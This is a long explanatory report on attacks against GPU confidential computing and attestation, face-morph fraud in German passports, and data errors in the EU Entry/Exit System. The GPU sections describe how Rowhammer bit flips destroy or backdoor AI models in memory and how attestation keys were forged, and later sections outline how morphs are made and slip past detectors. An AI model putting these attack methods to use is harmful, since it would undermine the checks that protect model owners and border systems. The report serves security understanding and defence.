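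A customer could therefore blame the hardware for a slowdown that comes mostly from software. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long start-up and attestation take.

### GPUHammer and the flipped bit

In many cloud services, customers take turns on the same GPU without any of this protection. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one customer could damage another's model without being able to read or write the other's memory.

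Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in tightly packed rows, and reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known for over a decade that this effect, called *Rowhammer*, occurs in the memory of ordinary processors. The Toronto team was the first to produce it on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Their program had only a normal user's rights, and the card's error correction was off, as it is by default.

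They found eight bits that they could flip, and used four of them against five well-known image-recognition models. For each bit, they made 50 attempts per model, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip would hit a different weight. In the worst cases, one flipped bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The models choose among 1,000 categories, so this is no better than guessing.

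One bit can have such a large effect because of how computers store weights. The models used a 16-bit format in which some bits hold a number's digits and others hold its scale. Flipping the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. When the model multiplies its inputs by this weight, the result is far larger than the other values in the calculation. Two of the four flips hit digit bits and had almost no effect.

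A hash of the model file would not have revealed the damage, because the file on the disk never changed. A check on the weights when they entered the GPU's memory would also have missed it, unless the operator repeated the check later. A bank would soon notice if its fraud detector stopped working, but Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which bit flips planted backdoors, which would be much harder to spot.

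Confidential mode blocks this attack because it gives the whole GPU to one customer. NVIDIA recommended that other users switch on error correction, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The GPU then stores extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in each small block of memory and detect two. On the A6000, error correction used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

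NVIDIA's remedy stopped the attacks known in 2025, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated it in August 2026. With error correction off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the GPUHammer experiment. At such rates, several flips sometimes fall in the same block. Two flips in a block trigger an error that shuts down the GPU, and three can make error correction change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

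On an A6000 with error correction on, the attacks caused a shutdown about once an hour. They also gave an ordinary user's program full control of the host computer. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the takeover then took minutes.

The attack worked on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The team found no bit flips on the newer cards it tested with the same type of memory, or on cards with other types, including the kinds used in large data-centre GPUs. However, a failed attack doesn't prove that these cards are safe.

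In new guidance summarised by the research computing network OSG (2026), NVIDIA advises operators to combine error correction with hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. It also advises them to watch for unusual errors and review how customers share GPUs. NVIDIA says the memory restriction can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host, but Lin and colleagues found one error that allowed the takeover even with the restriction in place. They say a thorough remedy needs stronger error correction or better defences in the memory chips, and a new driver can't supply either.

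### TEE.fail and the stolen attestation key

GPUHammer damaged a model on an unprotected GPU. *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, undermined the attestation reports that show whether a machine is protected.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a home-made device between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, and they bought much of it second-hand.

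The researchers could learn from the encrypted data because Intel's method is *deterministic*, meaning that the same data at the same place in memory always produce the same encrypted result. Suppose a protected program writes either "yes" or "no" to one location, and an observer learns that "yes" appears there as 7f. Whenever 7f appears there again, the observer knows the program wrote "yes", even without the encryption key. By matching repeated patterns while a fully updated Intel machine was signing, the researchers recovered a secret key that its attestation depends on.

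With that key, they could sign reports for unprotected computers. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. AMD's newest server processors were vulnerable to the same kind of eavesdropping, and the researchers extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected AMD machine.

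Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still regards physical attacks of this kind as outside what the technology is meant to stop. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack, even though AMD also considered that one out of scope.

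The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, where an outsider can't easily open the machine. It is less reassuring to a bank that bought the protection to avoid relying on the data centre's staff. Asad and Grunseid list "someone with physical access" among those confidential computing is supposed to keep out, but that promise is too broad after TEE.fail.

Some customers now ask for evidence of where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre, and other services accept only processors on an approved list. Both approaches make it harder for a stranger to pass off a computer outside a data centre as a secure server, but neither stops a technician in the approved building from tampering with the machine.

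### Forged reports without opening the machine

Two attacks in 2026 did not require physical access. In *Fabricked*, made public in April, a malicious provider changes how an AMD processor routes data between its parts while the machine is starting. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used this to read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware.

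The other attack broke AMD's defence against old firmware. A provider might install an old version with a known flaw to steal its signing key, then claim to run the latest version. To prevent this, AMD gives each version a different key, which the chip derives by hashing a secret seed many times. Roughly speaking, version 5 receives the result of 250 hashes and version 4 the result of 251. Someone who steals version 4's value would have to reverse a hash to get version 5's, which is impractical.

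The scheme works only if nobody obtains the seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract it from a processor in AMD's EPYC Milan series, the first to support SEV-SNP. From the seed they could calculate the key for any version, including versions AMD hasn't released. Updating a Milan server whose seed has been stolen therefore won't make its reports trustworthy again. In May, AMD published a security notice about the flaw the researchers used to gain access.

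Even where the protection holds, a provider may learn something by watching the protected machine from outside. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which the host traced which parts of memory a protected Intel machine was using. AMD also considers such *side channels* out of scope, and advises programmers to write code that doesn't reveal secrets through its timing or memory use.

A bank can set its Verifier to reject reports from Milan processors and follow the chip makers' security notices as closely as those for its own software. A ministry with very sensitive records could instead run the model on machines in its own building. Attestation would still help detect a changed driver, but the ministry would have to control who enters the server room, and the chips would still come from NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD.

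## Germany's passport photo rules and trust in identity documents

An electronic passport contains a chip that stores the holder's name, date of birth and photograph. The issuing country signs this data so that border computers anywhere can check it without contacting the passport office. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the standards that make this possible. The signature protects the photograph only once the country has signed it, so someone can still submit a false photograph beforehand. In May 2025, Germany changed how passport offices receive photographs, largely to prevent one form of this fraud.

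### The signatures on a passport chip

Each country has a signing authority, which keeps the country's main secret key for passports and uses it to issue certificates to *document signers*, the systems that sign individual passports. According to ICAO's *Document Signer*, a country might replace its document signer certificates every three months, for example, while the authority's own certificate stays in use much longer. If a thief stole one signer's key, the country would mainly have to worry about passports from a short period.

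The chip stores its data in several files, including one for the name, date of birth and passport number and another for the face image. The document signer hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signed list goes onto the chip, usually with the signer's certificate. The list serves the same purpose as the manifest for a signed AI model.

At the border, a computer carries out *passive authentication*, which Privacy by Design's *Passive Authentication (PA)* describes. The computer checks the signer's certificate with the public key of the country's authority, then checks the signature on the list of hashes with the signer's key. Finally, it hashes each file it reads from the chip and compares the hash with the one on the list. A replaced face image fails this last check, and a forger can't sign a new list without a key that the country's authority has certified.

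The root of trust is the authority's public key, which the border computer must already have from a reliable source. Countries exchange these keys directly or through a directory that ICAO runs. Without the right key, the computer can't tell a genuine foreign passport from a forgery signed with the forger's own key.

Passive authentication can't detect a copied chip, because an exact copy has the same files and the same valid signature. Inverid, which sells passport-reading technology, says such copies are trivial to make with the right tools. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) therefore lists authenticating the chip and authenticating the data as separate aims.

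One way to authenticate the chip is to give it a secret key that it can use but never reveals. In *active authentication*, the reader sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the reader checks the signature with the chip's public key. Someone copying the chip can read the public key but not the secret one. They can't substitute a new pair of keys either, because the public key is among the data that the country signed.

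ICAO doesn't require countries to include active authentication or the alternative, chip authentication. A border computer therefore can't demand this proof from every passport.

### How a morph gets a genuine signature

A *morph* is a face image blended from two people that can match both. Ngan and Grother (2025) credit "The Magic Passport", a 2014 paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, with the first description of morphing in the academic literature. Their document, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests morph detectors.

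Suppose the police are looking for Adam, and his friend Ben looks a little like him and has no criminal record. They blend their photographs, and Ben applies for a passport with the blended picture. The clerk sees that it resembles Ben and accepts it. The document signer then signs the picture along with Ben's real name and date of birth. Adam can now travel as Ben on a genuine passport issued by the state.

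Making the picture takes little skill. In the older method, a program marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and joins the points into triangles. It then moves each point to a position between its locations in the two photographs, stretches the triangles to fit and blends their colours. This can leave smudges around the irises, nostrils and lips, which the forger can retouch. Phone apps and AI image generators can also make morphs.

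The gate's comparison rule from earlier helps explain why both men match. Let *a* and *b* be the lists of numbers for Adam and Ben, each scaled to length 1. Assume that blending the faces simply blends the lists, with a share w from Ben:

m = (1 − w)a + wb

The table shows the score s between the morph and each man's face, first for two unrelated men (a · b = 0) and then for two who resemble each other (a · b = 0.4). The gate opens at a score of 0.6.

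| Pair | Ben's share | Score for Adam | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated | 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Similar | 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Similar | 30% | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Real face-matching models don't blend faces so neatly, and ageing and poor lighting also lower honest travellers' scores. But the calculation shows why criminals would look for an accomplice who resembles them, and why the blend needn't be even. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office as saying that blending in 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match. Adam and Ben might choose a picture that looks mostly like Ben, since he has to appear before the clerk.

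A morph passes every check that stops the other frauds:

| Fraud | Check on the signed data | Check on the chip, if it has one | Face comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the face image on the chip | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Copy all the readable files to another chip | Passes | Fails | Fails unless the traveller resembles the holder |
| Apply with a morph | Passes | Passes | Passes for both people |

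The data on Adam and Ben's passport have integrity and authenticity. They lack validity, because the picture isn't a true portrait of one person.

### Why clerks and face matchers miss morphs

People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented a study that tested untrained observers on morphs, photos that blend a fraudster's face with another person's. They accepted just over two-thirds of the equal blends as pictures of the fraudster, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Telling people about morphs beforehand improved the result by only 10%. Other studies found that people who check faces for a living do no better than the public. Robertson recommends choosing border staff with a natural talent for comparing faces.

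Better face-matching software hasn't solved the problem. At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST compared products from five leading developers over seven years. They had come to miss genuine matches markedly less often but were hardly any less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Developers train these models to recognise a person despite a new hairstyle or ten more years of age, so the models may also have learned to tolerate the differences between Ben and a morph of him.

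Nobody knows how common morphs are, since a successful one looks like an ordinary passport photo. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents reported seeing more than 200 morphing incidents each in 2024, and another 6 reported at least 50 each, according to Biometric Update. That adds up to more than 2,000 incidents, but several respondents may have counted the same ones, and people who attend such a conference are more likely than most to have encountered the problem. Ngan and Grother cite cases from Slovenia and a 2018 case in which German activists got a photomontage into a passport. They note that ordinary border and immigration work, not detection software, revealed the known cases.

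### How morph detectors work

A *single-image detector* examines only the suspicious photograph. It looks for traces that morphing software leaves, such as unnatural skin texture. A passport office can use it on a first application, when it may have no other picture of the applicant.

A *differential detector* also needs a picture known to be genuine, such as one that a border camera has just taken. One type tries to reverse the blending. Suppose that a spot on Adam's cheek has a brightness of 100 and the same spot on Ben's has 140, so an even blend has 120. When Adam stands at the gate, the program doubles the passport's value and subtracts the live one:

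2 × 120 − 100 = 140

The program has recovered Ben's value. Repeating this over the whole picture would give Ben's face, which doesn't match the man at the gate. If Adam had a passport with his own photograph, the result would be 2 × 100 − 100 = 100, and the program would recover Adam's value. Real pictures differ in pose and lighting, so researchers train models to do the reconstruction.

NIST measures two error rates. The *morph miss rate* is the share of morphs that a detector accepts as genuine, and the *false detection rate* is the share of genuine photographs that it flags as morphs. A miss rate means little without the false detection rate at the same setting, because a detector that flagged every photograph would have a miss rate of zero.

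Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that, as of July 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques.

By August 2025, according to NIST, the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at the same false detection rate, but only if they had trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90%, whichever software the forger used. In May 2026, Ngan still gave a figure of about 72% for one of the leading differential detectors.

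The dependence on familiar software favours forgers, because they can choose a new program while developers can train detectors only on the ones they know. *Arc2Morph* (2026) describes one of the newer morphing methods and notes that morphs have become steadily harder to detect. Some researchers now train detectors on artificial traces like those morphing leaves, without using any particular morphing program. This has made the detectors better at recognising unfamiliar morphs.

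Morphs are harder to detect when a passport office accepts paper photographs, because printing a morph and scanning it back in helps hide the evidence of manipulation. In the 2020 tests, the Bologna detector missed more of its own university's morphs after they had been printed and scanned. Most of the other detectors classified nearly every scanned picture as a morph, including the genuine ones. In October 2026, *Printed and Scanned* (2026) still described single-image detectors as fragile on such pictures.

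### What a passport office would do with the alarms

Germany issues about 14 million identity documents a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 applications contains a morph, and that every office has an earlier genuine picture to compare. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would then produce:

- 14,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.72 ≈ 1,000 correct alarms a year
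- 14,000,000 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 140,000 false alarms a year

Only about 1 alarm in 140 would be correct. Germany has about 11,000 municipalities, and the average one would get about one false alarm a month but catch a real morph only once in 11 years. By then, its clerks would probably have learned to ignore the alarms. It might be better to send all flagged pictures to a small team of specialists.

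Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the detector's threshold according to the risk and the staff available. A passport office could base it on how many flagged photographs its reviewers can handle in a day. False alarms matter more at an airport gate, because each one holds up a traveller. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries known to photograph applicants under supervision. A lower threshold makes more sense where people apply online and could easily submit a morph. The agency can then ask anyone it flags to come in for a new photograph.

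An alarm should start an investigation. When a passport office has only the submitted file, its staff can look for smudges and check the metadata, which occasionally includes the name of a morphing program. At renewal, they can also compare the new picture with the applicant's earlier ones.

Border officers have the traveller in front of them, so they can take a better picture than the gate did and compare moles, scars and ears. They can also run the face matcher on the passport, gate and new pictures. For an honest traveller, the two pictures taken that day should match each other best, and the new one should match the passport better than the hurried gate picture does. If the new picture still scores far below normal against a recent passport, the passport may contain a morph, although age, injury or surgery can also lower the score.

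A fingerprint check can be more conclusive. Ben gave his fingerprints in person when he applied, so if the passport stores them and the officer can check them, Adam's won't match, however well the two men blended their faces.

Ngan and Grother consider one of the most effective defences to be keeping morphed photos out of passports. The best way to do this is for an official or another trusted person to watch the photo being taken.

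### The German rules since May 2025

Until 2025, people applying for a German passport or identity card could bring a paper photograph, which the office scanned. Applicants controlled the picture until they applied, and scanning it could remove traces of a morph.

The Bundestag passed a law to change this in November 2020. According to BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the law was meant to strengthen security, particularly by preventing morphing. Since 1 May 2025, applicants have had their photograph taken digitally, either at the office or by a photographer or shop that sends it to the office electronically.

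The second option was a compromise. Photographers' associations intervened to keep a role for their members, according to the German interior ministry's presentation to an ICAO symposium, *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025). A registered photographer logs in with an electronic identity card, encrypts the picture and uploads it to a cloud service. The applicant gets a square barcode to show at the office, which uses it to retrieve the picture. The applicant never handles the file, so Ben can no longer morph his photograph between the studio and the office.

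BSI's guideline TR-03170 sets the security requirements for this transfer. One part covers the cloud service and the other the software, and BSI certifies products that meet the requirements. *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* (heise online, 2025) reported that no certified service was on the market as of June 2025, a month after the rules took effect. The providers were still going through the tests.

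A second guideline, TR-03121, covers the cameras and other equipment in the offices. BSI gave offices 18 months from 1 May 2025 to move to the current version, which became binding at the start of November 2026. By the time of a European Association for Biometrics workshop in 2025, five manufacturers had submitted 18 applications for certification and BSI had completed 14 of them.

The federal government supplies offices with a free device called PointID. Bundesdruckerei, the state printing company that co-owns Veridos, developed it with BSI and the Federal Criminal Police Office. PointID records a one-second video and picks the best of up to 30 images. It also checks for *presentation attacks*, in which someone holds a printed picture, a screen or a mask in front of the camera. Some municipalities use competing equipment, including smartphone software.

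Getting the devices into offices was difficult. There was no central list of all the authorities, and some authorities had outdated computers or nobody on site who could maintain them. The first devices arrived late, and the ministry had to ask the manufacturer to improve their quality. A pilot in eight municipalities had revealed some problems, but the ministry later concluded that a full pilot would have needed 32 authorities. It expected about 9,000 PointID devices to be in place by the end of 2025, and well over 90% of offices to eventually offer photographs on site.

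In August 2025, offices took roughly half of the photos themselves, according to Biometric Update. The rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud, so some offices were apparently still scanning pictures three months after the change.

The new system also costs money and takes time. One service charges photographers €0.75 for each picture they send. In its 2026 *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung*, the interior ministry listed digital transmission among the reasons each identity card application means more work for offices. In May 2026, Green members of the Bundestag formally asked the government how the new rules and PointID were affecting data security, ease of use and local businesses (Benner, von Notz and colleagues, 2026, *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen*).

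### A morph made before the upload

Encryption protects a photograph only after someone uploads it. If a dishonest photographer uploads a morph, the certified service will deliver it to the office unaltered, and the country will sign it.

Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute for computer graphics, makes a similar objection in *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection*. It warns that even certified digital processes remain vulnerable to untrustworthy providers and mistakes by officials, and that many other countries have less strict rules. The institute develops morph detectors, so it has an interest in concluding that Germany still needs them. But the weakness is real, because TR-03170 certifies how a photo is transmitted but not whether the photographer is honest.

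The reform does make the fraud harder. Ben used to need only a computer and a printer, but now he needs a photographer he can recruit or deceive. The photographer has to log in under a real identity, so uploading a morph leaves evidence. If the police found one morph and the system had kept a record of who uploaded it, they could examine every other picture from that account. Provenance records can be used in the same way to trace bad training data to its supplier.

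Photographing applicants at the office prevents them from submitting a morphed photo, provided that somebody is watching. Ngan and Grother rate unattended booths and phone apps below supervised capture because someone might show the camera a morph on a tablet. They accept certified photographers to spare applicants a long journey, if the staff are trained and vetted and send the pictures directly to the agency. German offices must be able to observe their devices at all times. One manufacturer complained at the workshop that this rules out many lobbies and waiting rooms with space for a device, but nobody would notice an applicant using a tablet there.

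A supervised photograph taken at the office is good evidence that the picture shows only the applicant's face. With a picture from a shop, the state relies on the photographer, so a morph detector would be most useful there. The shop's file has not been printed and scanned, so traces of morphing are more likely to survive than under the old rules. A detector could still miss a morph made with unfamiliar software. The office could reduce that risk by photographing the applicant at the counter and comparing the two pictures in a differential check, but it could then simply use its own picture for the passport.

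German rules also can't protect against morphs in foreign passports. Some EU countries, including Estonia, already generally took photographs at the office before Germany changed its law, according to a notice from the municipality of Hamm (Sieg). Others still let applicants submit their own. A criminal who finds the German system too difficult can look for an accomplice with a passport from one of those countries.

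### Photographs from before the reform

The reform didn't cancel any existing passports. If Ben obtained a ten-year passport with a morph in April 2025, both men can use it until April 2035. It will keep passing the signature checks, since what the signature verifies about the picture doesn't change with time.

If a country issues the same number of ten-year passports every month, and nobody loses or replaces one early, the share with photographs from before the reform falls steadily:

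share = 1 − (months since May 2025) / 120

At the beginning of December 2026, 19 months after the change, this gives 1 − 19/120, or about 84%. The share reaches 50% in May 2030 and zero in May 2035. If offices have continued to take about half of the new photographs themselves, only about 8% of valid passports now contain a picture taken at an office under the new rules. (Some offices took photographs on site before 2025, so the total is somewhat higher.)

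An airport that skips morph detection for countries with supervised capture could miss morphed photographs in German passports if it counted Germany among those countries. Most German passports in use predate the reform, and many of the newer ones contain a photographer's picture. The airport could use the expiry date to identify ten-year passports issued before May 2025 and keep checking them. To treat the newer ones differently according to where the photograph was taken, it would also need a record of which route the applicant used.

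Passport offices have a chance to find old morphs at renewal. When Ben applies again and has his photograph taken at the office, the clerk will have a genuine picture to compare with the suspicious one, as a differential detector requires. The detector may still miss the morph, and Ben can avoid the comparison by not renewing his passport. Until the passport is renewed or expires, border officers are most likely to catch Adam, but they have only a few seconds to look at him.

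## The Entry/Exit System and trust in border data

Border officers in most of Europe now use a database, the Entry/Exit System (EES), instead of passport stamps to check how long a visitor has stayed. It covers travellers from outside the EU who make short visits to the Schengen area, a group of 29 European countries that mostly don't check passports at the borders between them. These visitors may spend up to 90 days there in any 180-day period.

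The Entry/Exit System started on 12 October 2025, and countries introduced it gradually. On 10 April 2026, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central database, announced in *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) that all of them had it in place. Within months, although nobody had attacked the system, travellers who had gone home on time were finding that it still recorded them as being in Europe.

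### What the system records

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017) lists the data that the Entry/Exit System records. On a traveller's first entry, the border authority creates a file with their name, date of birth, nationality, sex and passport details, and takes a live picture of their face. Travellers who don't need a visa also give four fingerprints, normally from the right hand. For those with a visa, the border authority can use the fingerprints in the EU's visa database. Children under 12 and people who physically can't give fingerprints are exempt.

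At every crossing, the system adds the date, time and place to the traveller's file. On later visits, it checks that the traveller is the person in the file but doesn't need a new set of fingerprints.

A central program called the shared biometric matching service makes the comparisons. It converts each face or set of fingerprints into a template, a compact list of numbers like those the passport gate compares. Other EU databases for borders and policing are designed to use the same service.

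This matching is the AI part of the system. Counting the days requires only a fixed rule:

days used on date t = number of dates from t − 179 to t on which the file shows the traveller inside

The days of arrival and departure both count. If the total is more than 90 days, the traveller has overstayed. Anyone with a complete list of crossings could work this out by hand. The matcher depends on good pictures and the calculator depends on a record of every entry and exit, so one can fail while the other works correctly.

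### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

In a *one-to-one* check, the system compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the file for the passport they present. In a *one-to-many* check, it searches all the files for the same person. This is meant to catch someone already registered under another name or passport, who may have switched because they had used up their 90 days.

Both checks can make the same two errors as the passport gate, but the consequences differ.

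| Check | Wrong match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | An impostor passes as the traveller in the file | A genuine traveller has to see an officer |
| One-to-many | A newcomer appears to be somebody already on file | The same person may get a second file |

Searching many files is much harder than checking one. If f is the chance that two different people match by mistake, and N is the number of files, the chance of at least one wrong match in a search is

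1 − (1 − f)^N

provided that the comparisons are independent. By early 2026 the system held about 17 million travellers, according to Biometric Update's *Eu-Lisa positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment*. A face matcher that made one mistake in a million comparisons would be excellent at a passport gate. In a search of 17 million files, it would return about 17 strangers. To keep wrong matches to one search in a thousand, f would have to be about 1 in 17 billion.

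Fingerprints make this much easier to achieve, because a stranger would have to resemble the traveller in both face and fingerprints. But eu-LISA (2026) counted 978,940 travellers exempt from giving fingerprints between January and March 2026, and for them the search has to depend on the face.

The regulation also measures false matches differently from the way testing laboratories usually do. Suppose the system searches for 1,000 travellers, of whom 100 are already on file. It finds 98 of those, misses 2, and wrongly matches 2 of the 900 newcomers. The *false negative identification rate* is 2 out of 100, or 2%. The regulation defines the *false positive identification rate* as the share of returned matches that belong to someone else. The system returned 100 matches, 98 correct and 2 wrong, so this rate is also 2%. Testing laboratories usually divide by the number of newcomers instead,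 which gives 2 out of 900, or about 0.2%. A laboratory result can be compared with a legal limit only if both use the same denominator.

### How image quality changes the errors

A traveller might score 0.72 against her stored picture in good light, but only 0.57 in the afternoon, with a bright window behind her. If the threshold is 0.6, the gate then rejects her. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.5, but that would also admit an impostor who scores 0.55. Fixing the light would let the traveller through with the threshold still at 0.6, which keeps the impostor out.

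Poor pictures mostly cause missed matches, although blur and underexposure can also hide the differences between two people. The picture taken at first entry matters most, since a bad one will spoil comparisons for as long as the file is kept. EU law therefore requires facial images and fingerprints that are good enough for automated matching, and a Commission decision of February 2019 sets the specifications for their quality, resolution and use.

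If the camera can't take an adequate picture, the border authority may in exceptional cases copy the photo from the passport chip, after checking electronically that it matches the traveller's live face. That check could also accept a morph. Countries must report each year how often they use this exception.

In *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights*, its guidance for border guards, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that children, people with darker skin and people with facial injuries can be harder to photograph or fingerprint well. It recommends extra time, help or another procedure when capture is difficult. Guards may find this advice hard to follow when many people are waiting.

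### What NIST's tests add

A supplier can make its face matcher look good by testing it on easy pictures or on pictures similar to those it learned from. NIST avoids this by running every developer's software on the same photographs, which the developers haven't seen, and scoring it the same way, so the results are evidence of validity.

Independent tests can also show differences between groups of people that don't appear in an average. In 2019, NIST published results for 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. For many of the algorithms, the rate of wrong matches varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, the rate was generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests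 that the training data matter. The rate of wrong matches was also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly. The rate of missed matches varied much less between groups.

If a threshold gives one wrong match in 100,000 for one group, a hundredfold difference means one in 1,000 for another. At a gate with one-to-one checks, this mainly helps impostors from the second group. In a one-to-many search, the system is more likely to confuse innocent travellers from that group with somebody else. Young children are a particular concern because they have no fingerprints on file that could be used to correct the face matcher's mistakes.

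The 2019 results describe products from that time, and the differences varied greatly between algorithms. NIST's May 2026 comparison showed that leading products now miss far fewer genuine matches. An authority therefore needs results for the version it is buying, broken down by group, and should also test at the threshold it will use.

NIST's photographs came from visa, immigration, police and border records, so they were more realistic than pictures posed in a laboratory. But a test on stored photographs can't reproduce the glare in a particular terminal or how a tired family stands in front of a machine, and it leaves out travellers who were never photographed.

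### An exit that nobody recorded

Suppose a British traveller enters France on 1 March 2027 and flies home on 10 March, but the airport fails to record her exit. She has made no other trips that year when she returns to France on 1 June.

| Date | What has happened | True count | System's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | She leaves | 10 | 10 |
| 29 May | She is at home | 10 | 90 |
| 30 May | The system flags her as an overstayer | 10 | 91 |
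| 1 June | She returns | 11 | 93 |

The system counts 31 days in March, 30 in April, 31 in May and 1 in June, for a total of 93. Under the regulation, it flags a record without an exit as soon as the authorised stay runs out, without needing a person's approval, and adds the traveller to a list that the national authorities can consult.

When she arrives on 1 June, the face matcher correctly matches her to her file. The history in that file is wrong, and a more accurate matcher would only link her to it more reliably. The calculator also works correctly, applying the right rule to the crossings it has.

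A check on the file's integrity would not help either. Every item in it is true, since she did enter on 1 March, and nobody has altered anything. Numbering the records could reveal a deletion, but not an exit that nobody recorded, because that exit would never have had a number. Her file is incomplete, and the calculator treats the missing exit as evidence that she stayed.

Someone asking to enter the Schengen area must be outside it, so she must have left at some point since 1 March. Her true total on 1 June could be anywhere from 2 days, if she left on the day she arrived, to 93, if she left only that morning. The system uses the highest possible figure. Showing the officer "between 2 and 93 days, exit missing" would be more accurate.

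The system flags a missing exit because the visitor may still be in Europe illegally. If it treated every missing exit as a departure, it would never identify those people. But visitors who left without their exit being recorded get the same flag.

In October 2026, the novelist Jojo Moyes was flying home after five days in France when an officer at Marseille airport told her she had overstayed. She had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months, but the system hadn't properly logged her departure from Portugal in May. Pasola, in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, reports that the officer warned her of a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before correcting the record.

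Pasola writes for Which?, a British consumer organisation that has heard similar stories from dozens of readers. One reader's elderly parents decided never to visit Europe again after the system failed to record their exits through Bilbao. Officers at the border between Serbia and Romania held another traveller for two hours because the system had no record of that person entering through the Channel Tunnel.

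Moyes had no exit stamp to show the officer, because the new system has mostly replaced stamps. Stamps were often smudged and easy to misread, but they gave the traveller a separate record to compare with the government's. A boarding pass can serve the same purpose if the traveller keeps it.

### Duplicate files

The Dutch border police, the Marechaussee, have warned in a published notice that the Entry/Exit System may hold several files for one person, omit an entry or exit, or contain data that differ from a traveller's real movements. As a result, automatic gates may reject people, and the system and the EU's online calculator may give the wrong number of remaining days.

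A duplicate can arise when a one-to-many search misses an existing file. It can also arise when the border authority has no fingerprints or facial image to search with. If a traveller has renewed her passport, for example, a search by the new number may miss her old file. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, an officer told one of the Which? readers that the gates had rejected him because he had "multiple EES accounts" and the system couldn't determine which to use.

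Duplicate files can also hide people who have overstayed. If someone has spent 110 days in the area, but one file shows 60 days and another shows 50, neither file shows a stay over the limit. Border police therefore have as much reason as travellers to want the files merged.

### When queues made officers switch off the biometrics

After the full launch in April, airlines and airports reported waits of two to three hours, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports*. Some airports stopped registering faces and fingerprints. The European Commission had expected trouble and allowed countries to suspend parts of the system for 90 days after 10 April, with a possible 60 more, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April*. In August, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces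 more operational constraints at checkpoints* that some authorities had to switch the system off when too many travellers arrived at once.

Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland asked to keep this freedom past its 6 September end date. Their joint letter of 7 July mentioned "significant difficulties" but supported the system itself, according to Pitsuriak's summary of Politico's reporting. The Commission had insisted there would be no extension. But by mid-September, officials had informally let the nine countries delay full biometric checks indefinitely, according to *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026).

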